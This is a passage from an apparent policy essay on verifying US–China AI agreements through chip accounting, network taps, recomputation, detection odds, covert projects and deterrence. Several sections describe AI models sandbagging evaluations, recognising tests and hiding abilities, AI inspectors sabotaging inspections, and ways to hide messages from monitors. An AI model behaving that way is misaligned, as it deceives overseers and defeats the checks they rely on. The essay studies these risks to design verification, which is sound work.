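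5. The facility tests whether the computations followed the rules and tells the inspector the result.

The operator may fear that the taps leak secrets, and the inspector may fear that the operator has tampered with them. Cankaya and colleagues therefore split the light in the optical fibre that carries the hashes, so that the operator can read everything the inspector receives but can't change it. The device also rewrites details in which an operator could hide a message, such as the exact timing of each data packet. Where this requires random numbers, the two sides generate them together.

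The design aims to stop the results of secret training from leaving a data centre, but it doesn't directly prevent the training. A government could therefore train a model in secret, expel the inspectors and then remove the model. Cankaya and colleagues plan further taps on the connections inside the data centre, which would make secret training easier to detect. They also assume that physical monitoring has ruled out any other connection to the outside.

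The secure facility needs two sets of guards. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the inspector's side supplies and protects the computers, while the operator's side controls the surrounding room and everything that leaves it. The operator's guards might shield the room against radio signals and search people on their way out. If the facility reports only "pass" or "fail", each audit reveals at most one bit, so a thousand audits reveal at most 125 bytes.

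### How many records must inspectors check?

Spot checks on records work in the same way as spot checks on registered chips. If an operator has falsified a fraction f of its records and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, an operator falsifies 0.1% of its records and inspectors check 3,200. The chance that they find at least one falsified record is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96%.

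| Share of records falsified | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A power that falsified the records for 1% of a stock of 5 million H100-equivalents would free 50,000 of them for secret work, and about 300 checks would probably expose it. The figure of 300 assumes that every record covers the same amount of computing. If some records cover much more than others, inspectors should choose those more often, because a cheat could otherwise hide a very large training run in a few records.

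Random checks can also miss the one part of a training run that was faked. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Inspectors can repeat a segment, the training between two neighbouring checkpoints, and see whether they get the same result. But Baker and colleagues warn that a cheat could join pieces of different training runs and present them as one. Only the segments where the pieces join would fail the check. If there were one such segment among 10,000, checking 300 at random would have only a 3% chance of finding it.

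Inspectors would therefore also need tests that take little compute and can be applied to every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's weights. They could require the operator to start from random weights and use the training data in a random order, which makes a false training history harder to construct. The random-order requirement doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, because the data doesn't exist in advance to be shuffled.

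### Can inspectors reproduce the same answer?

An honest operator can fail a check because AI chips round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, so two runs of the same computation may not match exactly. If this made 0.1% of honest records fail, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Inspectors could accept near matches instead, but a cheating operator could then hide messages or extra computation within the differences they allow.

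*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way for a customer to check a company's training or inference. The customer repeats parts of the work inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip meant to keep even the chip's owner from seeing or altering what runs there. Hashes show whether anyone has changed the recorded data, and the customer allows small numerical differences between the original and repeated results. A rival government would have much more reason than a company to exploit that allowance.

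Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of these differences aren't random. In tests of language models on rented Nvidia chips with standard software, repeated runs matched to the last bit when the type of chip, the software and the settings stayed the same, even on different physical chips. The exceptions came from a few software routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. One important setting, the number of requests that a chip processes together, changes constantly, but an operator can record it as one extra number for each step, so that every check gives a pass or a fail.

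Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates several types of Nvidia chip on ordinary processors and predicts their results exactly. An inspector could use it without owning or trusting the rival's chips. He tested it mostly on separate parts of Qwen 3 4B, a small language model, and also on the whole model. These tests covered only inference, and Huawei's chips would need their own emulator.

Emulation is also slow. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that it takes around 10,000 times as much computing as the original work. Emulating only a sample of the work reduces this burden. If a data centre answered a billion similar requests between audits, emulating 3,200 of them would take about 3% as much computing as answering them all.

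### Was the data centre doing anything else?

An operator could declare most of its work truthfully and run a secret project on the remaining chips. Inspectors could look for this through "compute accounting", adding up the chip time that the declared work needed and comparing it with the time available. For example, 100,000 chips have 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the declared work needed 60 million, the other 12 million could keep nearly 17,000 chips running all month.

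Those chips may simply have been idle or inefficient. According to Baker and colleagues, AI chips run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their theoretical speed, depending on the work and how well engineers have organised it. A cheat could declare that a training run reached 40% of the chips' theoretical speed when it reached 50%, freeing a fifth of the declared time for something else. It could also submit programs padded with pointless calculations that it never carried out.

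Sensors could help detect secret work, which may use extra electricity or change the pattern of consumption. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies this idea to the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip. The recordings cover training, inference and work unrelated to AI, and some include episodes of training that the researchers hid within declared inference. Detecting secret work this way would be harder for a whole data centre whose owner was trying to disguise the pattern.

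Baker and colleagues expect large margins of error even from good sensors. A 5% margin on a stock of 5 million H100-equivalents would leave 250,000 unaccounted for. Exempting classified military work would create a similar gap, because a government could move its secret research into the exempt buildings.

### How do the main proposals compare?

Baker and colleagues combine six layers of verification: security features built into chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They intend each layer to be able to verify compliance by itself. If three layers each had a 30% chance of missing a violation, and their failures were independent, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. But a government that controlled the chip designers, the data centres and the staff could weaken several layers at once.

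The chips could provide the most detailed evidence, by signing certificates that record which code and data produced each result, but they are also the hardest part to secure. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its and AMD's security technologies in 2024, and engineers usually can't fix hardware flaws after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Network taps inside a data centre could avoid some of these problems, but each would collect a terabyte of data every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so inspectors would have to analyse it immediately or keep only samples.

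In *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues propose installing simple verification devices in every data centre and using a separate data centre that both sides have examined to run checks without exposing secrets. They deliberately assume difficult conditions: developers can spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, and treaties have to cover even secret government uses of AI.

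*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, focuses on proving that a country isn't carrying out a large training run. The operator would show that its declared work leaves too few chip-hours for such a run. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access can often make up for missing technology, so a country willing to admit inspectors could start sooner.

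| Proposal | What it could prove | What the inspector learns | Hardware needed | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues: chip security | Which code and data produced each result | Certificates or test results | AI chips with stronger security | Unsolved problems, and some chips may need replacing |
| Baker and colleagues: network taps | Traffic between chips fits the declared work | Results of confidential analysis | Taps and perhaps redesigned network equipment | Needs substantial research and engineering |
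| Baker and colleagues: sensors and recomputation | Declared work explains most of the chip time | Test results and an estimate of unexplained use | Up to one sensor per chip, plus a secure facility | Unsolved technical problems |
| Baker and colleagues: people and intelligence | Whether someone knows of a violation | What people disclose or agencies find | No special hardware | Usable soon, but of uncertain reliability |
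| Harack and colleagues | Data centre computations follow the rules | Results of confidential tests | Devices in data centres and a jointly examined data centre | Not possible today, likely after a few years of intense work |
| Scher and Thiergart: accounting | Too little chip time remains for a large training run | Activity records and test results | A data centre that both sides trust | Needs years of research |
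| Scher and Thiergart: bandwidth limits | Groups of chips cannot efficiently train together | The layout and speed of connections, but no code | Modified connections and physical monitoring | Needs only minor changes to existing technology |

Bandwidth limits work because training requires chips to send far more data than inference does. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but very slow connections to everything else. A connection limited to one megabyte a second could carry more than 100,000 words of text every second. But chips that train a model together have to exchange corrections to its weights. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full set of corrections at two bytes each would take 23 days to send. Developers are finding ways to send less, so the parties would have to keep lowering the limit.

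This could help enforce a ban on large training runs. It would be less useful for a balanced-growth agreement, because AI systems that do research mostly read and write text and code. An inspector who could see only the connections would struggle to tell a thousand AI systems designing a better algorithm from a thousand answering customers.

Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules on data centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. At the growth rate in Gan's model, compute would grow about a thousandfold in that time. Rules on weapons that use AI are even harder to verify, and Harack and colleagues expect the prospects to improve only from "very limited" to "limited". The powers would therefore still have to judge much of each other's military strength in other ways.

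### What have engineers built?

The first pilots are small. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two that were under way in 2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is assembling a system that taps the network traffic of a rack of H200 chips and recomputes some of the work. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes the results, including failures.

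These are the developers' own accounts of work in progress. The tests at Lucid's site should be especially useful because most of the proposals have never been tested against a determined attacker. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version of their device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and that the parts would be relatively cheap. But they want the design to work for data centres with 100,000 chips or more, and a successful test on a single rack would leave much of that problem unsolved.

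### Could the powers test each other's models?

Testing models directly would let the powers compare what their AI can do, instead of guessing from the number of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe certified evaluations, in which both sides approve the test program and run it in a trusted execution environment. This hides the model's weights from the inspector and prevents the owner from altering the result. The inspector also compares a hash of the tested model with a hash of the one in use, so that the owner can't submit a weaker model.

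Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy technology. That pilot involved a willing company. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work, published in March 2026, warns that current chips may not be secure against a well-resourced government. It also notes that AI capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

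Certified tests can still give misleading results, because an owner could train a model to do badly on them. Balanced growth would give the owner a reason to do so, since a power that appeared to be falling behind could claim the right to grow faster. The model might also detect that it is being tested and hide its ability without being told to. Tests can therefore prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. For this reason, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) treats evaluations as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of compliance.

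Training records would provide a useful cross-check. Baker and colleagues suggest testing whether a model's performance improves with training as established trends predict. A model that used ten times as much compute as its predecessor but scored no better would warrant further investigation. The secure facility could also combine its record of training compute with the test score to estimate the developer's algorithmic efficiency, and report only the estimate. The powers could then account for software in their ratio without handing over their algorithms. But if a developer deliberately made its model score poorly, its algorithms would look less efficient than they were.

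### Could inspectors watch the research itself?

Scher's June 2026 study lists 28 mechanisms for checking restrictions on AI research under an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence.

| Purpose | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, search warrants, sting operations |
| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | Code review, resident auditors, monitoring of staff computers |
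| Checking declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods, data and inference |
| Preventing the spread of AI that can do AI research | 3 | Limits on developing such models, better security |

A few of the 28 aren't verification in the usual sense. Telling researchers the rules, for example, makes accidental violations less likely but doesn't detect deliberate ones. Some of the 28 have long precedents. The United States has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections of any site at short notice, though no country has used that right.

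Small experiments would be very hard to find. Scher cites research that found developers had made about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need big clusters. Inspectors who review training code on declared clusters could notice a new method when its inventors try to use it at scale.

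Many of these mechanisms would not transfer easily to balanced growth. A new training method is evidence of a violation under a halt, but a balanced-growth agreement would allow both powers to invent new methods unless its terms included software. Scher expects criminal penalties under a halt to reduce work on advanced AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls this speculative. Balanced growth would leave most of that research legal, so inspectors would have far more of it to examine. Code review would still be valuable if it showed that one power's methods were improving much faster than the other's.

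### AI systems as inspectors

Reviewing so much code would probably require AI. Baker and colleagues compare three kinds of inspector. Fixed software is predictable, but its designers have to anticipate every way of cheating. People can follow up on a suspicious finding, but they remember the secrets they see. An AI inspector could also follow up on findings, and the parties could erase its memory afterwards. It might read a company's entire code and report only that the company had used a prohibited training method.

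Both powers would have to trust the AI inspector. Scher notes that an operator might trick it with carefully written code, and that it might be incompetent or even try to sabotage the inspection. The parties would also have to confirm that it had reviewed all the code it was supposed to. If Washington and Beijing couldn't agree on one system, each could supply its own and treat a warning from either as grounds for investigation. That would make violations harder to hide but also increase false alarms. If each system wrongly accused an honest operator 2% of the time, and their errors were independent, at least one would do so about 4% of the time.

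Forethought's idea of AI systems that automatically punish violations, including those by their owners, goes beyond inspection. In the earlier example of a secret data centre found after 3 months, this could remove the 5 months of deliberation and cut the total from 20 months to 15, within the 18-month breakout time. But a false alarm would also trigger punishment before anyone could question the evidence.

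As Forethought recognises, the rival would have to check such a self-commitment system. It would need to know that the system in operation was the one it had examined, that the system would receive accurate information and act on it, and that the owner couldn't switch it off. Hashes could help with the first. The second would require testing how the system would behave in a crisis that had never happened. A system that could recognise tests might punish its owner in every test but not in a real crisis.

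The owner would also have the system's weights and control the building where it ran. MIRI acknowledges that no current defence can stop a determined attacker who has a model's weights from bypassing its rules of behaviour. Self-commitment would therefore still need outside monitoring, and perhaps hardware held by the rival.

A more modest option is to train ordinary AI systems to refuse to help break an agreement. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably feasible for the systems of 2024 after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems doing engineering work could also report violations. A government could remove that behaviour or never train it in, but the people who carried out the order would know about the violation and could report it themselves.

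## Would a secret programme be found in time?

A power that wanted to build AI in secret would have to evade satellites, chip accounts, workload checks, foreign spies and its own staff. Any of these might miss the programme for years, but it takes only one to expose it. Suppose three of them each have a 30% chance of exposing it in a given year, and their failures are independent. The chance that all three miss it is 0.7³, or 34%, so the chance that at least one finds it is 66%. Over two years, that rises to 88%.

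As with the layers of checks inside data centres, though, the failures probably wouldn't be independent, because one government could falsify import records, hide payments and silence whistleblowers all at once. If there is a 25% chance that it can permanently stop all three channels from revealing the programme, the chance of discovery in the first year falls to 49%, and the chance of ever discovering the programme is at most 75%, however long it runs.

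| Time since the programme began | Three independent channels | 25% chance that one failure blinds all three | Three channels that rely on one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 41% | 31% | 16% |
| 1 year | 66% | 49% | 30% |
| 2 years | 88% | 66% | 51% |
| 5 years | 99.5% | 75% | 83% |

The last column describes three channels that are really one, such as three agencies that all depend on the same informant.

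A fourth channel with the same weakness would leave the chance of detection within five years at 75%. A fourth channel that the cheat couldn't interfere with, such as the rival's own satellites, would raise it to 96%, even if that channel also had only a 30% chance of detecting the programme each year. Inspectors should therefore care more about how a new channel could fail than about how many channels they already have.

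A secret programme must also be found early enough for a response to work within the breakout time. In the earlier example, a secret data centre gives its owner a decisive lead in 18 months, and the rival's government takes 5 months to choose a response. If sanctions take 6 months to work, the rival has 7 months to discover the site, and three independent channels have a 46% chance of finding it in that time. If sanctions take 12 months, the rival has one month, and the chance is under 9%. To reach 95% within 7 months, the rival would need about 15 independent channels of this quality.

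As with rival AI inspectors, more channels also mean more false alarms. If each channel has a 2% false-alarm rate, three independent channels would raise at least one false alarm about an honest power about 6% of the time. A government that waited for two channels to agree would cut that to about 0.1%, but its chance of catching a real programme in the first year would fall from 66% to 22%. The government would do better to investigate whenever one channel raises an alarm, and wait for a second before punishing the suspected power.

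A clean record should reduce suspicion too. If a government initially sees a 20% chance that its rival is cheating, a year without a finding from any of three independent channels should lower that estimate to 8%, and five years should lower it to about 0.1%. If the government suspects that a single failure could have caused all three to miss the cheating, five years without a finding lower the estimate only to 6%.

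### How big a project could a state hide?

The most detailed estimates come from the AI Futures Project's work on Plan A, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the *AI 2040* scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030, so a covert project that starts near the beginning of the deal has about ten years to break it.

AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of open research questions that followed the scenario, says the team's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. In the discussion below it, a reader quotes the plan's supplement, which assumes that China begins a competent effort to divert chips a year before the deal and that the US makes a competent effort to find them. The supplement estimates that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval)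 without giving the US unambiguous evidence. The reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which the reply says is "before accounting for detection". Astral Codex Ten similarly reports that inspectors would trace 98.5% of existing chips.

The smuggling record suggests that these estimates may be optimistic. Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China is about 3% of the world total, and even its low estimate is about 1.5%. Those smugglers had several years and faced weak enforcement, whereas Plan A assumes that governments search hard and share records. Its estimate therefore depends on enforcement much better than any so far.

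### Why would it take a decade?

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive strategic advantage. One branch of the scenario implies that a covert Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents would reach superintelligence in about 2044.

In the scenario, a secret programme would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence, even though the deal stops the leading developers when they are only about a year away. The leading developers could finish in a year only because they have vastly more compute than a secret programme would. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, with around half of them doing AI research.

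AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. Suppose that a leading developer would have used a fifth of the world's research compute, or 20 million H100-equivalents. The covert project has a fortieth of that. If the rule holds over so wide a range, a year of the leader's work would take the project

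6^(log₁₀ 40) ≈ 18 years

The interval gives a range of 7 to 28 years. Gan assumes that compute matters less, so a tenfold cut in it slows research by a factor of only about 3.2. On that assumption, the project would need about 6 years and finish well before 2040.

The calculation also assumes that the project's methods improve only through its own work. But Plan A requires developers to publish their research, so a covert team could copy it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a hypothetical company that discovers how to make AI learn continually on the job. Companies and nonprofits worldwide quickly notice the discovery, which the paper calls "a huge gift" to any covert project.

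AI Futures Project replies that algorithms spread to covert projects but compute doesn't. Plan A therefore improves legal AI mainly by adding chips and heavily limits progress in algorithms. The limits would have to be very effective. Suppose that published methods multiply what the covert project can do with each chip by a fixed amount every year:

| Yearly gain in efficiency from published research | Time to do the leader's last year of work |
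|---|---|
| None | 18 years |
| 10% | 11 years |
| 100% | 4.4 years |

Most estimates put current efficiency gains at much more than 100% a year. Even so, inspectors might catch the project. If they need one of the 4.4 years to decide and respond, three independent channels, each with a 30% chance a year of detecting the project, would have a 97% chance of finding it in the time that remains. A 25% chance that a single failure had blinded all three would lower that to 73%. Ordinary monitoring is therefore much more likely to catch a slow covert project than a fast one, but it is unlikely to catch either if the state can blind every channel at once.

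A large enough breakthrough might make the shortage of chips irrelevant. One reader points out that if a human brain does about a million billion operations a second, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could match at least 1.5 million brains. A covert team that learned to use its hardware as efficiently as a brain does would then have plenty of compute. A similar objection appears in the discussion below *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The reply there is that sudden architectural improvements that need far less compute than the leaders use have been rare, and that such a breakthrough would be more worrying if there were some reason to expect much more effort on finding one under Plan A. There may be such a reason, because by the mid-2030s the scenario has millions or billions of AI systems working at the level of the best human minds, and some of them could be looking for ways to learn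 with less compute.

The AI Futures Project hopes that new technology will eventually settle whether anyone is running a covert project. It wants faster work on lie detectors and on AI auditors that keep what they read private. It also worries that a single government could take control of lie detectors, and wants people to develop them openly.

### What changes when both powers keep growing?

A covert project could overtake legal AI more easily under Plan A than under balanced growth, because Plan A holds legal AI at a ceiling. Under a balanced-growth agreement without a ceiling, the declared programmes would keep advancing while the covert project tried to catch up.

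In Gan's model, a follower can't overtake a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower's own research allows. This might take little of the leader's compute. In his main example, the leader uses 50% of its compute for AI research at full speed but could stay ahead with 0.86%. The share is so low because this follower's own research is 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same level of capability. If the two were equally skilled, the leader would have to match the follower's research compute. A leader with tens of millions of H100-equivalents could still do that easily against a hidden stock of 500,000.

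However, the covert team doesn't have to win the whole race, because it could instead use its chips to develop one weapon, such as a way to track submarines or break into military networks. AI Futures Project hasn't decided whether its deal should ban AI "superweapons". A cheat could gain a military advantage by secretly building them under a ban, but both sides might race to build them without one. A balanced-growth agreement would have the same problem, and a covert weapons programme might have almost no effect on the measured ratio.

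A power that wanted to win the whole race would probably use the chips it had declared. If it had 4 million H100-equivalents and secretly switched a quarter of them from commercial work to research, it would gain a million for research, twice as many as the covert project in Plan A has. Or it could leave the agreement openly, expel the inspectors and use all its chips.

| Type of defection | Compute available | Likely first evidence | What the rival has to do quickly |
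|---|---|---|---|
| Covert project | Hidden chips | Missing chips, informants, intelligence | Detect it |
| Secret diversion | Part of the declared stock | Workload checks | Detect it and respond |
| Open breakout | The whole declared stock | Expelled inspectors or a formal withdrawal | Respond |

An open breakout would be detected immediately, but the breakout time may be very short. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, compares the chips that pile up during a deal to tinder because they would make a later intelligence explosion faster. In Plan A, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, one that would have taken a year without the extra chips would take two weeks if it started in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day if it started in 2040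 (about 600 times as fast).

The defector could speed this up further with software. Under Plan A, companies publish new algorithms, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that left the deal could start using all the banned ones at once.

These times are probably underestimates. A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that more chips can't speed up every step. If an experiment takes a week, a two-week sprint has time for only two rounds, however many experiments run side by side. Another commenter argues that today's language models pick up deep new skills only through retraining, which takes far longer than generating ideas. But even with Gan's weaker link between compute and speed, a year's progress would take about five weeks in 2033 and less than four days in 2040. A chip register that countries update every 90 days would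 be too slow to catch a sprint of either length.

Balanced growth would have the same problem. If both powers doubled their compute every year for ten years, each would have about 1,000 times as much, and by Davidson's rule a year's progress would take about three days. That growth would leave a small covert project too far behind to catch up, but it would also make an open sprint much faster. Forethought suggests freezing the stock of chips first and letting AI improve slowly through software. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but they would find it very hard to destroy chips they had already built. The drawbacks are that software leaks to covert projects more easily than hardware, and that AI which improves through software may be harder for people to understand and control. A balanced-growth agreement could take a middle course by setting a slow rate of growth in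 compute.

### What should happen after a discovery?

The injured power first needs evidence that others will accept. An informant's report might convince Washington, but Washington couldn't publish it without exposing the informant, and Beijing would deny it. A right to inspect any suspicious site at short notice would help, because inspectors could turn a secret tip into evidence everyone can see. If the accused power refused to let them in, other governments would learn something from that too.

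A small violation calls for a small penalty, but the penalty must be larger than the violation if discovery is uncertain. Suppose the two powers declare 6 million and 4 million H100-equivalents, as before, but the smaller also hides 400,000. The smaller power could restore the ratio by giving up 400,000 chips, or the larger could add 600,000. Either would only cancel the gain, so a power that sometimes escaped discovery would still come out ahead on average. If the chance of discovery is 66%, the penalty has to be at least 1.5 times the violation, or about 610,000 chips. If the chance is 30%, it has to be at least 3.3 times, or more than 1.3 million. Weaker monitoring therefore requires harsher penalties, which make mistaken accusations more dangerous.

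The threat to respond by racing may not be credible, because a race can be worse for the leader than letting the rival win. In Gan's main example, a race carries a 40% chance of catastrophe, and the leader still has a reason to carry out the threat. The leader would no longer have a reason if that chance rose above about 53% and everything else stayed the same.

Suspending some of the cheat's compute would be safer, and Plan A includes a tool that could do this. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of Kokotajlo's interview, explains that the plan is meant to be reversible. If the deal collapses, the powers destroy the compute they have added since it began, partly through kill switches that the rival controls. In one version, a country's chips stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the other side. The rival could withhold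 the messages from a tenth of the chips for a few months, then resume them if the accusation turned out to be false. But if the cheat had secretly disabled the mechanism, the rival might not find out until it tried to use it.

### Can the threat of sabotage replace an agreement?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states could deter an aggressive bid for dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage might begin with covert cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat is believable because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. They also want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to allow some transparency into data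 centres.

MAIM could work with less precise information than a balanced-growth agreement needs. A state would only have to know that its rival was close to a commanding lead, not whether the rival had 40% or 42% of their combined strength. Sabotage can also work much faster than sanctions. In the example with an 18-month breakout time and 5 months of deliberation, a cyberattack that worked within days would leave almost 13 months for detection. Three independent channels would have a 69% chance of finding the site in that time, compared with under 9% if the state relied on sanctions that took a year.

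But MAIM still requires states to observe their rivals, and in some ways to know more about them. Sabotage requires a project's location, which an informant who reveals its existence may not know. If a state spread 500,000 H100-equivalents over 50 sites of 10,000 each, near the limit of what satellites can reliably find, its rival could destroy 40 of the sites and still leave 100,000 running. The rival would also have to recognise a bid for dominance. CNAS doubts that the arrival of AGI would be observable, which is a serious problem for MAIM because it depends on acting before a particular danger point. A state that can't see that point approaching has to choose between waiting too long and attacking on suspicion.

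An agreement could supply some of what MAIM lacks, because declared sites would be easier to locate and the terms would define a violation. Plan A therefore builds the threat into the deal as "mutually assured compute destruction", which the blogger Zvi describes as a version of MAIM in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada, where the United States could do the same.

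Forethought doubts that either country would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence stops a country from firing first because its rival would fire back. By the same logic, China might not attack America's data centres after catching America cheating, because America would then destroy China's. America could also copy its models and algorithms elsewhere before the attack, so China would suffer heavy losses and might still lose the race.

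Destroying compute could even make the balance worse. In Plan A, China has 20% of the world's compute by 2040 and the United States 35%. Each country also keeps a reserve its rival can't threaten, in proportion to the compute it had before the deal, so China has 8% of the reserves and the United States 80%. If both lost everything else, China would go from a little over half of America's compute to a tenth of it. A balanced-growth agreement would need reserves in the agreed ratio, or the weaker power would have little reason to punish a cheat.

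A rival that destroyed a defector's data centres would also have to destroy its chip factories and billions of robots, because the defector could quickly use them to rebuild. Davidson expects this to mean destroying most of the physical economy, and points out that Nvidia has successfully lobbied Washington over the much smaller matter of export controls. As a possible remedy, he suggests a drastic form of automatic punishment in which highly reliable AI systems would bomb the data centres without human approval.

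A defector might also move quickly, using its new AI to disrupt the rival's forces and flying in troops to guard its own data centres. To prevent that, Davidson suggests that the United States keep no military presence in or near the country that hosts its data centres. If a third AI power such as Europe caught up, it might have to put some data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States would then depend on China to punish a European violation, and would have no way to respond if China and Europe broke the agreement together.

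## Would the major powers accept being observed?

Most of the stronger forms of monitoring need the consent of the country being monitored. A government that intends to keep an agreement may still refuse, because inspectors who confirm its compliance may also learn how to defeat the country.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, and rivals could often keep the same balance if they all spent less. The obvious reason they don't is that each fears the others will cheat in secret, but a state can remove that fear by letting its rivals look, so Coe and Vaynman ask why states so often refuse.

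In their model, one state can arm secretly and the other can monitor it. Monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would do better to use what it learns to attack or start an arms race. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the watched state can safely allow, no deal is possible.

With the payoffs used earlier, each power gets 3 per period while both comply and 1 if both race, and a patient power must face at least a 5.6% chance of detection per period to be deterred from cheating. Suppose each percentage point of detection also gives away secrets that raise the inspecting power's payoff from racing by 0.2. At 5.6%, racing would be worth about 2.1 to the inspecting power, which is less than 3, so the deal can hold. If each point raised the payoff by 0.5, racing would be worth 3.8, and the inspecting power would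 break the deal itself. A bigger prize for cheating requires more detection, which gives away more secrets. If a 12-period dash could win a prize worth 100 per period, detection would have to reach 24%, and racing would be worth 5.8 even at the lower rate of leakage, more than the 3 from complying.

Coe and Vaynman also find that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat and however slow the response. With perfect monitoring, a cheater would gain no head start, so neither side would be worse off than if it had never signed. Nitze's test is stricter, because under it even instant detection can be useless if the response is slow. His test seems safer for balanced growth, because a power that has held back its growth for years to preserve the ratio may be weaker when the deal collapses than if it had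 raced from the start. Coe and Vaynman also assume that a state can't expect to arm much in a single period, which may not hold during an intelligence explosion.

### Palaces, empty cupboards and missile factories

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing international inspectors. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself rather than hidden weapons. The United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to enter his palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived there. They also needed access to the office that had concealed the weapons programmes, and that office handled his personal security too. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections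 posed to the regime.

American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The claim about the war is doubtful, because a government already trying to overthrow Saddam may have wanted more than disarmament. But the case shows that an honest state can look guilty when it refuses inspections, which would be dangerous between two powers already looking for signs of a breakaway.

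Between the world wars, the great powers could limit battleships without inspectors, but not aircraft or armies. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked a limit. Allied inspectors in defeated Germany had shown that such checks could work. Britain refused to accept them at home, though it had no cheating to hide, because they would have exposed its military weakness. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. The head of the Admiralty called the shortage the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had found out, it would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. A power that was behind its permitted share under a balanced-growth agreement might also refuse inspectors to hide its weakness.

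Coe and Vaynman point out that the powers could have made violations obvious by banning all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, but would have lost the vehicles' economic benefits. A ban on all large data centres would likewise be fairly easy to check, but it would destroy the wealth that balanced growth is supposed to preserve.

The INF Treaty is the most encouraging case. In the early 1980s American negotiators demanded inspections "anytime anywhere". Moscow refused, and Washington eventually realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. The negotiators later agreed to more limited inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders had also concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and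 incompetence. Some Soviet violations could still have escaped notice, but both governments judged the arrangement good enough.

The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure shows how much was at stake, but not how often the trade-off, rather than some other dispute, prevented a deal.

### Where would AI data centres fall?

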